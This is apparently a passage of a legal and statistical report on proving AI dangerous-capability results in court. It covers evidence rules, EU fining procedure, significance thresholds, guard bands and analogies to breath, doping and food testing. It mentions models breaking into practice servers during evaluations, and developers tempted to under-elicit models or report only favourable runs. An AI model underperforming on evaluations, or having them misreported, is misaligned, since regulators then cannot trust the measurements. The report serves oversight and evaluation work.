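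The committee discussed the proposal again in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), experts on the panels struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The firm reported no vote on the rule that day. In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the project.

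Even if the rule passes, it may have little effect on disputes about re-tests, because it concerns output that a party offers in place of an expert's opinion, such as a program's conclusion that two works of art are similar. When a model breaks into a practice server, its commands are the behaviour under examination, and the regulator isn't asking the court to believe anything the model wrote. An expert would normally describe the test and interpret the results, so Rule 702 would apply directly.

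Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed the term "computer-generated conclusions". That term would make this clearer, because a command typed into a server is not a conclusion in that sense.

If a language model reads a transcript and decides that an attack succeeded, a regulator who uses that verdict is relying on it being true. In the joint exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, one such grader disagreed with human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language. If the regulator offered the verdict without an expert, Rule 707 would apply to it. If an expert relied on the verdict, the court would examine that reliance under Rule 702, as the committee's draft note confirms. Either way, someone would have to show that the grader was accurate.

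### Proof and review in the EU

The AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose model for breaking the Act's rules intentionally or negligently. The closest case law comes from competition law, where the Commission also investigates and fines companies. The EU courts would probably apply the same basic principles to the AI Act, though that is an inference.

In competition cases, the Commission has to prove the infringement, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Baustahlgewebe* (1998), a case about a steel-mesh cartel. Any remaining doubt benefits the company because of the presumption of innocence. In *JFE Engineering* (2004), the General Court required evidence precise and consistent enough to support a firm conviction that the infringement took place, a standard the courts do not express as a percentage. The court allowed the Commission to meet it with the evidence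 as a whole, so a re-test that would not be enough alone might be enough together with internal emails, other evaluations or incidents involving the model.

EU courts assess evidence freely, so no rule sets the weight of a given type of evidence in advance. In *Dalmine* (2007), the Court of Justice held that the only relevant criterion is the evidence's reliability. A re-test by the Commission need not meet the Code of Practice's definition of reproducibility, which holds the data, code and conditions fixed, because the Code sets expectations for providers' own evaluations and is not a rule of evidence for the Commission. A provider contesting the re-test would do better to explain why the different conditions make the result unreliable than to cite that definition.

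A provider can challenge an adverse Commission decision in the General Court, which reviews whether the decision was lawful and, under the AI Act, can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has some latitude in complex technical assessments, but under *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the court must still check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, includes all the relevant data and can support the conclusion. If the Commission ran five sets of fifty attempts and relied only on the set most favourable to its case, its evidence would not meet that standard. Appeals to the Court of Justice are limited to points of law, so the General Court is normally the last place to argue about a re-test's sample size or error bars.

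The requirement of intention or negligence also limits what a higher score can prove. If the model's true success rate was 10%, the developer had about an 11% chance of seeing 2 or fewer successes in 50 independent attempts. To show that a developer with that result had been careless, the Commission would need other evidence, such as evidence that its scaffold was plainly inadequate or that it had left out other runs.

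### Could a provider check the Commission's result?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. Under Article 2, a decision requesting access to a model must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of that access. The Commission can request the model's weights, access to the servers that host it and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity.

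These powers are wide enough to address many causes of variation. The Commission could ask for a server that no other customer uses, a deterministic mode, a fixed model version and enough speed to prevent timeouts. If it tests through the ordinary public service instead, a provider may fairly ask why the Commission did not control those factors.

Article 2(3) makes the result harder to check. The Commission may require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This power is justified because a provider that saw the tasks could train the model on them or teach it to refuse them. But with logging disabled, the provider would have no record of the prompts, the outputs or the state of its servers, and the regulation does not require the Commission to keep an equivalent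 record.

Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, Article 7 gives the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing and submit evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. Before the deadline, a provider can ask for more time, but the Commission will consider whether an extension would harm the investigation.

The provider can ask to see the file only after receiving those findings. Under Article 8, it gets the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. The unredacted file goes only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who cannot be the provider's employees and may not pass on what they read. In exceptional cases, the Commission may withhold documents even from them. The right of access also excludes the Commission's internal documents. The regulation does not say whether these include raw transcripts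 from the Commission's own re-test, which could become an important dispute.

A lack of computing power is unlikely to prevent a provider from repeating a re-test within 21 days. If each attempt cost $168, the median for a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy network, fifty attempts would cost $8,400, and a provider could run many of them at once. If the question concerns the same ten tasks, about four runs through them by each party would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 14 points, under the assumptions used earlier.

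The outside experts will have difficulty obtaining the test itself, because they need the task environments, scaffold, settings and grader in working order. European Commission rules set no deadline for granting access to the file, and the 21 days may start before access is granted. If the experts receive everything on the tenth day, they have 11 days to rebuild the test, run it and write up the results. The provider's engineers, who know the model best, cannot help with confidential tasks. If the experts run those tasks on the provider's servers, someone also has to stop the provider from logging them.

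The provider needs the Commission's copy of the logs most if it wants to replay a particular attempt, because a replay requires the prompts, seed, tool outputs and server settings. It can check a success rate without the original outputs if its experts have the test materials and the same model version. If nobody kept the transcripts, new attempts could still support or undermine the claimed rate, but no one could find out whether a particular reported success was genuine.

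Twenty-one days is therefore enough to repeat a modest re-test if the Commission hands over a complete, working package at the start. Without one, the provider would probably have to ask for an extension and base its argument on its own tests.

### Why 5% significance is not the civil standard

In most American civil cases, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not. A p-value below 0.05 does not meet that standard by itself, because it doesn't mean there is a 95% chance of a real difference.

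A result can fail a significance test and still meet the civil standard of proof. The regulator's 9 successes in 50 attempts are an example if the attempts are independent and the regulator must prove a success rate above 10%. If the rate were exactly 10%, chance would produce nine or more successes 5.8% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the 5% threshold for significance. But if every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the rate is above 10% is now about 97%.

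A developer would object that this starting point is unfair because it assumes a 90% chance that the model is over the limit before any testing. If the starting chances of being above and below the limit were even instead, with all the rates on each side equally likely, the probability that the model is over the limit would be about 79% after testing, which still satisfies "more likely than not".

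The starting assumption matters more if both parties measured the same rate and the tribunal combines their results. The combined 11 successes in 100 give a probability of 69% under the first assumption and 20% under the second. A tribunal that wants to use such figures has to ask the expert which assumption they used.

Conversely, a significant result can fail the civil standard. If 100 of 1,000 re-tests involve a real difference, and each of those has a 25% chance of detecting it, as in the invented case with separate sets of tasks, about 25 of them will be significant. About 45 of the other 900 will also be significant by chance, so only 36% of the significant results would reflect a real difference.

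### "Two or three standard deviations"

American courts have most often discussed statistical significance in discrimination cases. *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977) concerned grand juries in a Texas county where 79.1% of the population was Mexican-American. Over 11 years, 339 of the 870 people the county summoned were Mexican-American. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Supreme Court said that with such large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

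The phrase leaves plenty of room for argument, because two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 0.046 and three to about 0.003. The invented case falls between them, at 2.2 standard deviations, if all the attempts are independent.

*Hazelwood School District v. United States*, decided later in 1977, more closely resembles a dispute over a re-test. Over two years, the district hired 405 teachers, 15 of whom were Black. The shortfall in Black hires was less than two standard deviations if the comparison was with St. Louis County outside the city, where 5.7% of teachers were Black, but more than six if the city was included, which raised the figure to 15.4%. The Court sent the case back to decide which labour market was relevant, and noted that it was not requiring precise calculations of statistical significance.

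The choice of task population affects a re-test in the same way. In the invented case, the gap is about 3.2 standard errors for the same ten tasks but only about 1.3 for separate sets of tasks. Courts and regulators have to decide which comparison matters before they can use a threshold of two or three standard deviations.

The Supreme Court has avoided setting a fixed threshold for statistical significance. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four justices wrote that the Court had never suggested that a particular number of standard deviations decides whether a plaintiff has made an initial case. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Court unanimously rejected the argument that reports of a drug's side effects could matter to investors only if they were statistically significant. Neither case was about proving a measured capability, but both make it hard to argue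 that American law requires a p-value below 0.05.

### How strongly do the results point to different rates?

A likelihood ratio compares how well two explanations predict the same data. In the invented case, one explanation is that the developer and the regulator measured different success rates. The other is that they measured the same rate and got different results by chance.

With independent attempts, the rates that fit best are 4% and 18% under the first explanation and 11% under the second. The probabilities of the observed sequences of successes and failures are then

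two rates: 0.04² × 0.96⁴⁸ × 0.18⁹ × 0.82⁴¹ ≈ 1.31 × 10⁻¹⁴

one rate: 0.11¹¹ × 0.89⁸⁹ ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁶

The first number is about 15 times the second, so the data favour different rates by at most about 15 to 1. The ratio is a maximum because the calculation uses two rates chosen after the results were known. If the first explanation instead allows each rate to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the second allows the same range for a single shared rate, the ratio falls to about 1.8 to 1.

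The Bayesian calculation that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gave the earlier figure of a 98.6% probability that the regulator's rate was higher, but it assumes that the two rates are not exactly equal. If a tribunal began with even odds that they were equal, a ratio of 1.8 to 1 in favor of a difference would put the probability that the regulator's rate was higher at about 63%.

The maximum also depends on how the parties chose their tasks. For large samples, it is roughly exp(z²/2), where z is the gap divided by its standard error. A result at the 5% threshold (z = 1.96) therefore favours a real difference by no more than about 7 to 1. The table gives the exact figure for independent attempts. The figures for the other two cases are approximations that assume half the variance lies between tasks.

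| Assumption | z | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 2.2 | 15 to 1 |
| Same ten tasks | 3.2 | about 150 to 1 |
| Separate sets of ten tasks | 1.3 | about 2.3 to 1 |

A tribunal has to multiply the ratio by the odds of a real difference that it had reason to accept before seeing the result. At the full 15 to 1, even odds become a probability of 94%, while odds of 1 to 20 become a probability of only 43%.

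Those earlier odds depend heavily on how the parties ran their tests. If both used the same version, code and settings, a real difference would be surprising, and chance or an unnoticed change in the model would be explanations to consider seriously. If the regulator used a better scaffold, the two rates were almost certain to differ before anyone ran a test, so proving that they differ would achieve very little. The tribunal would instead need to decide which scaffold the legal limit applies to and whether the rate with that scaffold exceeds it.

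The regulator's own result is weaker evidence about the limit than about the gap. Its 9 successes in 50 runs are about 4.4 times as likely at the best-fitting rate of 18% as at a rate of exactly 10%. A tribunal would also need to consider how many runs each party left out, whether the recorded successes were genuine and how much scores usually vary between evaluators. The ratio reflects none of these, and a serious problem with any of them could outweigh it.

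### Has a tribunal decided such a case?

It is unclear whether any tribunal has ruled on a disputed re-test of a model's capabilities. An EU judgment would have had to come very quickly, because the European Commission's procedural regulation entered into force only on 10 August 2026. In the United States, *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025), a chapter of the federal judges' manual on scientific evidence, describes the case law on AI as limited. Baker Botts found that only a handful of courts had even considered whether an expert's AI prompts can enter the record. The first parties to litigate a re-test may have to rely on cases from other areas of law, such as those on jury selection, teacher hiring and steel cartels.

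## What tolerance do other regulated measurements allow?

Some regulated measurements allow no excess over the legal limit, while others allow results more than double it. Prosecutors in England and Wales don't charge drivers whose breath alcohol is less than 5 micrograms over the limit of 35. When the EU began testing emissions on real roads, it let diesel cars emit 2.1 times the normal limit for nitrogen oxides. Yet a batch of infant formula fails EU food rules if a single sample contains salmonella. Most of these rules deal with errors in measuring something that doesn't depend on the tester, so they are only a partial guide to tests whose result depends on the tester's effort and tools.

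### How far apart can two results be?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives laboratories a rule of thumb for comparing two results. It comes from ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (1994), part 6 of the standard ISO 5725, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued word for word in 2003. If single results have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of σ√2. With normally distributed errors, 95% of differences are smaller than 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, which the standard rounds to 2.8σ. This gives two limits:

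repeatability limit: r = 2.8σ_r

reproducibility limit: R = 2.8σ_R

Here σ_r is the standard deviation of results from one laboratory using the same set-up, and σ_R is the standard deviation of results from different laboratories. Under the standard, if two results differ by more than the relevant limit, both are suspect and should be investigated.

In the invented case, suppose again that both parties used the same ten tasks and that half the variance lies between tasks. A score from fifty attempts then has a standard deviation of about 3.1 percentage points, and the 14-point gap is well over the repeatability limit of about 8.8 points. But the developer and the regulator are in effect different laboratories, so the reproducibility limit is the right one. If differences between evaluators' set-ups add a standard deviation of 5 points, σ_R is about 5.9 points and the reproducibility limit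 is 16.5 points, which is more than the gap. Even with unlimited attempts, ISO's formula for comparing averages would not bring that limit below 14 points.

The 5 points are a guess, but the standard's checks apply only to a standardised method whose σ_r and σ_R are already known, and dangerous-capability tests appear to have no published σ_R. The checks also apply only to measurements on a continuous scale. A success rate comes from counting passes, and its noise depends on the rate itself. With fifty independent attempts, the standard deviation is about 2 points at a true rate of 2% and about 7 points at 50%. A single tolerance in percentage points would therefore be too loose for rates near 2% or too strict for rates near 50%.

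### How a guard band moves the error

A guard band deals with a different problem, a single result close to a legal limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a JCGM guide published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), covers such decisions. Its simplest rule treats the measured value as if it were exact, and the two sides share the risk of error. When a measurement falls right at the limit, either decision has about a 50% chance of being wrong.

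A guard band moves the decision point away from the limit. Authorities put it beyond the limit (guarded rejection, in the guide's terms) if they want clear evidence of a breach before they act, and inside the limit (guarded acceptance) if they want clear evidence of compliance.

The guide's example of guarded rejection is a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. The speed limit is 100 km/h, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding. They should issue tickets from

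100 / (1 − 0.02 × 3.09) ≈ 107 km/h

If drivers instead had to show, with the same confidence, that they were within the limit, the threshold would be about 94 km/h. The table shows how each threshold would affect two drivers, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Ticket issued from a reading of | Driver really doing 99 km/h gets a ticket | Driver really doing 104 km/h escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 94 km/h | 99% | almost never |
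| 100 km/h | 31% | 3% |
| 107 km/h | almost never | 93% |

The radar is equally accurate in all three rows. Moving the threshold from 100 to 107 km/h protects the lawful driver but lets the other driver go almost every time. A more accurate radar would reduce both errors.

A laboratory also has to work out how wide the guard band should be, and it needs a wider one when it knows less about its own errors. In another of the guide's examples, a laboratory tests farm animals for the steroid nandrolone, which has a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory adds a known amount of the drug to ten clean samples and finds that its measurements have a standard deviation of 0.20. To be 95% sure that the threshold has been passed, it adds a guard band of 1.83 × 0.20 and treats a sample as suspect if it measures 2.37 or more. If the laboratory knew its standard deviation exactly, the multiplier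 would be 1.645. With three samples instead of ten, the multiplier would be 2.92 and the decision limit would rise to 2.58.

### Breath tests

New Jersey makes it an offence to drive with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the state's Supreme Court decided when prosecutors could rely on the Alcotest, a machine that estimates this concentration from breath. The machine measures each breath sample with both infrared light and a fuel cell, so two samples produce four readings. All four must lie within 0.005 percentage points of their average, or within 5% of it if that range is wider. If they don't, the machine prompts for a third sample. The lowest acceptable reading is used as the result, and a report without two samples in tolerance is inadmissible as proof that the driver was at or over the limit.

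In one of the court's worked examples, the readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. They average 0.086, so the permitted range is 0.081 to 0.091. The reading of 0.080 falls just below that range, which makes the report inadmissible even though all four readings reach the legal limit. The court used agreement between readings to check whether the machine had worked properly, which is a separate question from whether the driver had drunk too much.

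The State had weakened this check. After a trial court misdescribed the existing tolerance, the State had the manufacturer reprogram the machine to accept readings within 10% of the average. Third tests became very rare. The State argued that this had not affected any driver's substantive rights, but the Supreme Court pointed out that some drivers had lost a third test that might have cleared them. It ordered the State to recheck every pending case that relied on two samples. A regulator that widened its tolerance to avoid repeating a model evaluation would be open to the same objection.

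New Jersey doesn't add a guard band. In *State v. Miceski* (2011), a driver asked for a further deduction from the reading because of the 0.005% margin of error. The court refused, reasoning that a properly administered test already takes that margin into account. This is not quite right statistically, because four readings can agree closely and all be too high. The *Chun* court had better reasons for confidence, since the machine drops extra digits instead of rounding up and its conversion from breath to blood understates most people's alcohol level.

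British law is more generous to the driver. Under section 8 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, only the lower of two breath readings counts. If a driver is exactly at the limit and the two errors are independent, the chance that both readings are too high is 25%, compared with 50% for a single reading. *Road Traffic*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales, adds a guard band. The limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but prosecutors do not charge drivers with the main offence below 40.

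An earlier version of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* went further and let a driver whose lower reading was 50 or less ask to replace it with a blood or urine specimen. Parliament had removed this option by April 2015. Very different readings lead to more tests. In an appeal judgment published by the National Archives, a driver's first two readings were too far apart to be reliable. He chose to give two more, and the prosecution relied on the lower of those, 59.

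### Car emissions on real roads

A margin can also be wide enough to look like a new limit. Euro 6, an EU emissions standard, limits nitrogen oxides from diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. When the EU added a test on real roads, the European Commission multiplied the limit by a conformity factor. EUbusiness reports that this allowed cars 168 milligrams (a factor of 2.1) during a transitional period and 120 milligrams (a factor of 1.5) afterwards. The Commission justified this margin, which favoured manufacturers, by citing "statistical and technical uncertainties".

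If the extra 40 milligrams were a guard band giving 95% confidence of a breach, the road test's standard uncertainty would be about 24 milligrams, or 30% of the limit. The transitional margin of 88 milligrams would imply about 53 milligrams, or two thirds of the limit. Road test results do vary with traffic, weather and driving style, but the word "transitional" suggests that the Commission was also giving manufacturers time to adapt. The EU has since cut the factor to 1.1 for newer types of car.

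Paris, Brussels and Madrid went to court, arguing that the Commission was using the factor to change the emission limit itself, which it had no right to do (Tatì, 2019). The General Court agreed that the Commission had no power to amend the Euro 6 limits for the road tests, according to its press release, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018).

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed in *Joined Cases C-177/19 P to C-179/19 P* (2022). The Court of Justice of the European Union set the judgment aside and declared the cities' actions inadmissible because the cities were not entitled to bring them. The ruling did not approve the factor, so it is still arguable that an agency that applies a legal limit cannot add whatever margin it likes. A legislature that wants a tolerance for model evaluations could avoid this argument by writing the tolerance into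 the law.

### Doping tests and the second sample

The World Anti-Doping Agency uses guarded rejection, which gives the athlete the benefit of the doubt, for substances that are banned only above a certain level. For the asthma drug salbutamol, the threshold is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine, but laboratories report a violation only above a decision limit of 1,200. The agency calculates the guard band between the two from the largest measurement uncertainty it allows, so every laboratory uses the same decision limit regardless of its own precision.

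Officials also divide each athlete's urine between two bottles, A and B. If the A sample tests positive, the athlete can have the B sample analysed, and the case based on the A sample fails if B does not confirm it. British drug-driving law has a similar safeguard. The CPS explains that a suspect can ask for part of the blood specimen and have an accredited laboratory test it, and that the level the prosecution's laboratory reports already includes an allowance for error.

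Testing an athlete's second sample can reveal a laboratory mistake, but it can't show whether the athlete would test positive next week. The closest equivalent for a language model is regrading the saved work from the original attempts. Running new attempts would instead sample the model's behaviour again.

For most banned substances, any amount is a violation, so the laboratory has to identify the substance but not measure it against a limit. This is close to checking an existence claim.

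### Food samples and existence claims

EU food law applies similar reasoning to whole batches. Regulation 2073/2005 specifies how many samples to take and how many of them may fail. For salmonella in dried infant formula, it requires 30 samples of 25 grams and allows no failures, so the whole batch fails if even one sample contains the bacteria.

A clean result is much weaker evidence. If 1% of such portions were contaminated and evenly mixed through the batch, the batch would still pass 74% of the time. At 10%, it would pass about 4% of the time. The rule for minced meat that people will eat raw requires only five samples, so a batch with 10% contamination would pass 59% of the time. A pass doesn't prove that the batch contains no salmonella, just as fifty failures don't prove that a model can't do a task.

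The number of samples matters as much as the ban on failures. If a law banned models that succeed even once at a dangerous task but did not set the number of attempts, its strictness would depend on how many attempts the regulator could afford. The food rule fixes the number of samples in advance, so neither side can choose it after seeing the first results.

### Where the comparison breaks down

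Before a breath test, the Alcotest measures a solution with a known alcohol concentration of 0.10% and must read between 0.095% and 0.105%. In *Chun*, the court relied partly on the machine's accuracy with known solutions when it rejected claims that the software was fundamentally defective. No model has a known true success rate. An evaluator could check part of the harness with a script that solves a known share of the tasks, but this would not show how well the scaffold brings out a real model's ability.

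Reference checks have limits even for breath tests. Experts who examined the source code in *Chun* found a fault that could make the machine report the wrong final result after a third sample. The fault did not affect the individual readings, so readers could still work out the correct result from the printed report. A decade later, the New Jersey Supreme Court said its 2008 finding of reliability covered machines calibrated under a particular protocol. Likewise, a finding that one evaluation suite is reliable would not automatically cover a modified scaffold or a new grader.

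Evaluators could measure disagreement the way laboratories do. ISO 5725-2:2025 describes an experiment for estimating repeatability and reproducibility, which can also give a preliminary estimate for a method that is not yet standardised. It works best when every laboratory tests the same uniform material. Open model weights are ideal because every evaluator can have an exact copy, whereas two breaths from the same driver always differ a little. Evaluators could also be accredited as laboratories are, though accreditation would show only that they followed a sound procedure, not that they elicited the model's best performance.

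The most serious difference is that a model's score partly measures the tester, because a better scaffold or a larger budget can raise it, whereas a better breath machine gives a more accurate reading of the alcohol that is already there. Errors in model evaluations also tend to lower the score. A careless evaluator may record a false pass, but weak prompts, broken tools and short time limits all make the model do worse.

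The British rule of using the lower reading is therefore a poor model for re-tests. Both breath readings come from a machine that the police control, and the driver can't arrange for one of them to be low. If a tribunal always used the lower of two capability scores, it would accept the developer's 4% over the regulator's 18% however badly the developer had run its test. Developers would then have a reason to put as little effort as possible into elicitation.

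Emissions tests are the closest comparison, because a car's result also depends on how and where someone drives it. The EU therefore specifies the conditions under which a road trip counts as a valid test. A rule on model capabilities would also have to specify the tools, the budget and the number of attempts before any margin made sense.

The choice of who gets the benefit of the doubt carries over to model evaluations, because it depends on the consequences of a mistake and not on the instrument. The margin protects drivers and athletes because they face punishment. Parents can't see salmonella in infant formula, so the food rule protects the child. A model evaluation could lead to a fine or to an urgent safety measure, and there is no obvious reason to use the same margin for both.

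## What tolerance and what record should a tribunal require of a model re-test?

A tribunal should choose its tolerance according to what the party relying on the re-test wants to prove. If the dispute is about whether a transcript is genuine, it makes sense to require identical outputs. If it is about how often a model succeeds, the result should clear a margin based on measured variation. If it is about whether the model can do a task at all, one preserved and verified success should be enough. In every case, the tribunal should require both sides to keep a full record and report every attempt.

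No court or regulator appears to have adopted any of the four rules below, and arguments without a named source are inference.

### Identical outputs

Under the strictest rule, a re-test counts only if another expert can repeat it and get the same text. The best argument for this rule is that it leaves little to dispute. A judge can compare two texts without a statistician, and an edited transcript would fail at once. The rule is also becoming easier to satisfy. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that runs a model entirely in whole-number arithmetic, so that rounding no longer depends on the server. The system then produces a cryptographic proof that the model generated a given text from a given prompt.

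But the rule would not resolve the invented case. Neither set of attempts would repeat exactly on an ordinary public service, so the tribunal would have to reject both the developer's 4% and the regulator's 18%. Even if both sets repeated exactly on deterministic servers, their percentages could still differ.

A law requiring developers to give regulators a deterministic mode would help settle disputes about transcripts, but not about success rates.

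### A fixed margin

A legislature could instead set a fixed margin, such as 5 percentage points. Two results would count as consistent if they were within 5 points of each other, and a regulator would have to measure at least 15% to enforce a 10% limit. Everyone would know the margin before testing began, so nobody could choose it to suit the results. In the invented case, the two results are inconsistent and the regulator's 18% is high enough, though it would be too low if the margin were 10 points.

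The same margin can be strict or generous, depending on the number of attempts. If two parties each make 50 independent attempts with a model whose true success rate is 10%, their results will differ by more than 5 percentage points about 40% of the time. With 500 attempts each, that will happen less than 1% of the time.

The legislature could solve this by also fixing the number of attempts, as EU food law fixes the number of samples. A fixed margin is then reasonable for one standard test near one limit, though someone has to work out a new margin for every new set of tasks. Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar division for AI standards, in which general standards would define the methods and standards for particular uses would set the numerical thresholds.

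### A margin based on measured variation

An expert can also calculate the margin from how much results actually vary. If the law specifies the ten tasks, the margin above the limit is

1.645 × √(s² + σ_w² / (nT))

where s is the standard deviation between evaluators' set-ups, σ_w² the variance between attempts at the same task, n the number of tasks and T the number of attempts at each. The multiplier of 1.645 gives a 5% chance of finding a breach when the true rate is exactly at the limit.

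This rule has the advantage of rewarding careful testing, since a party that makes more attempts gets a narrower margin. But s is unknown for dangerous-capability tests, and the outcome of the invented case depends on it. Suppose again that half of the variance lies between tasks. If s is zero, the margin is about 5 points, and the regulator's 18% exceeds the threshold of 15%. If s is 5 points, the threshold rises to almost 20% and the regulator loses. The regulator loses once s exceeds about 3.8 points. These figures rely on normal approximations, which are rough with only fifty attempts.

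If the law is about hacking ability in general, the margin also has to allow for the choice of tasks. The threshold is then about 22% even if s is zero.

The parties can reduce their dependence on an unknown s by having each team run the other's scaffold. If the regulator's team gets about 4% with the developer's scaffold and the developer's team gets about 18% with the regulator's, the scaffold probably explains the gap, and the tribunal can decide which scaffold the law refers to. If each team's score stays about the same after the swap, the experts should look for differences in servers, model versions or reporting. The swap would take another hundred attempts. It would not show how much evaluators vary in general, but the tribunal might no longer need that figure.

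### One verified success

If the regulator claims only that the model can succeed at a task, the tribunal could accept a single success, provided the regulator has preserved the transcript and the saved work and an expert has confirmed both. The regulator would not have to show that the model succeeds again at any particular rate. This standard suits dangers in which an attacker can keep trying.

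A developer would object that a regulator with a large enough budget will eventually find either a grading error or a success so rare that it hardly matters. Independent regrading catches most grading errors. The legislature should decide how to treat rare successes, and if it does not want a duty to depend on a one-in-ten-thousand event, it should write a limit on the success rate into the law, as in the invented case.

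Because of that limit, the regulator's nine successes would not be enough under this rule, even if an expert verified all of them. If the law instead applied to any model that can do one of the ten tasks, the developer's own two successes would prove that the law applied, provided they were genuine, and the regulator would not need its re-test.

### Who should bear the risk of a wrong decision?

A guard band changes the outcome of the invented case. The regulator wins if the tribunal compares 18% with 10% directly, but narrowly loses if the tribunal must keep the risk of a false finding below 5%, because a model with a true rate of exactly 10% would score 18% or higher 5.8% of the time. If the 18% had come from 100 attempts, the regulator would win under either rule, because such a model would score that high only about 1% of the time.

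The table compares three thresholds for fifty independent attempts.

| Duty applies from | Chance of catching a model with a true rate of 5% | Chance of missing a model with a true rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 successes: the developer must show that the rate is below 10% | 72% | almost zero |
| 5 successes: no guard band | 10% | 2% |
| 10 successes: the regulator must show that the rate is above 10% | almost zero | 44% |

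In the top row, the public is well protected, but most developers with a 5% model face a duty that should not apply to them. In the bottom row, developers are well protected, but the public bears the risk. A larger test eases this trade-off. With 200 attempts and the same protection for developers, the chance of missing the 20% model falls from 44% to about 1%.

The European Commission's Code of Practice already makes uncertainty count against a developer that wants to skip independent external evaluation of a model. The developer may do so if the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

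A tribunal could set different thresholds for different consequences. It might require 10 successes to uphold a fine, because a fine punishes the developer, and accept fewer for a temporary safeguard. It would treat 2 to 9 successes as inconclusive and ask for more attempts. In the invented case, the developer got 2 successes and the regulator got 9, so both results would be inconclusive.

### Deciding when to stop

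Adding attempts after an inconclusive result can bias a test. Suppose a regulator runs large batches, tests all the results so far for significance at the 5% level after each batch, and stops as soon as it gets a significant result. If there is no real difference, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five batches and 19% after ten. With no limit on the number of batches, a false alarm is eventually certain.

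The remedy is to fix in advance either the number of attempts or a stopping rule that allows for checking the results more than once. For example, the regulator could commit to making 50 attempts and finding a breach if at least 10 succeed. If fewer succeed, it would make another 50 and find a breach if at least 16 of the 100 succeed. If the true rate is exactly 10% and attempts are independent, this plan gives a false alarm 5.3% of the time. It misses a model with a true rate of 20% about 12% of the time, compared with 44% for the first 50 attempts alone.

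An evaluator who stops at the first success can show that a behavior occurs, but will tend to overstate how often it occurs. If the true rate is 1%, evaluators who stop at the first success and divide one by the number of attempts will report 4.7% on average, because those who succeed within the first few attempts report much higher rates.

Developers, by contrast, are tempted to stop testing before a rare ability appears. A rule could prevent this by setting a minimum number of attempts based on the lowest legally relevant success rate. For a rate of 1%, the minimum would be the 299 attempts calculated earlier.

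### Reporting every attempt

Fixing the number of attempts achieves little if a party can run the whole test several times and report only the best set. Each side should therefore give the tribunal a dated plan and a numbered list of every attempt, including pilot runs, crashes and attempts it threw out. Parties should be free to exclude attempts for reasons stated in the plan, such as a server failure, but they should report the result with and without those attempts. If the regulator had left out ten failed attempts, counting them would lower its success rate from 18% (9 in 50) to 15% (9 in 60).

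The opposing side needs a way to check that the list is complete. If the regulator used the developer's servers, a count of requests or a bill for the tokens would reveal extra attempts without exposing the secret prompts. A tribunal could also keep the parties from picking favourable seeds by having each supply the number that determines the other's seeds. Solberg's system uses the same idea, deriving the seed from a number that the customer supplies so that the company running the model can't choose it.

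A developer might also commission three outside evaluations and submit only the most favourable one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for sympathetic auditors. A list of every evaluation the developer commissioned, including unfinished ones, would serve the same purpose in litigation.

### The cost of a fair test

The other side should also have a chance to run its own test, because new attempts can show whether the regulator's set of attempts was unusually lucky. This goes further than the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which is for a chance to correct factual errors.

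The table shows how much such tests might cost at $168 per attempt, the Zero Energy figure used earlier. Failed attempts may cost more or less, and prices vary widely between tasks and models.

| Purpose | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One more set of the same size | 50 | $8,400 |
| Each team runs the other's set-up | 100 | $16,800 |
| Reduce the guard band's misses to about 1% | 200 | $33,600 |
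| Look for a 1% success rate on one task | 299 | about $50,000 |
| Look for a 1% success rate on each of ten tasks | 2,990 | about $500,000 |

Computing costs are probably a poor excuse for a small sample when a developer is claiming a rate, but a better one when it has to rule out rare successes on many separate tasks. In that second case, a tribunal could accept fewer attempts, as long as the developer claims only what those attempts support.

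Expert time may be harder to find than computing power. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, including design, debugging, runs and analysis, but a provider may get only 21 days, or about 15 business days, to answer the Commission's findings. The Code also expects developers to give evaluation teams enough computing power for re-runs. It would be reasonable to expect the developer's and the regulator's experts to have the same in a dispute.

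### What the record should contain

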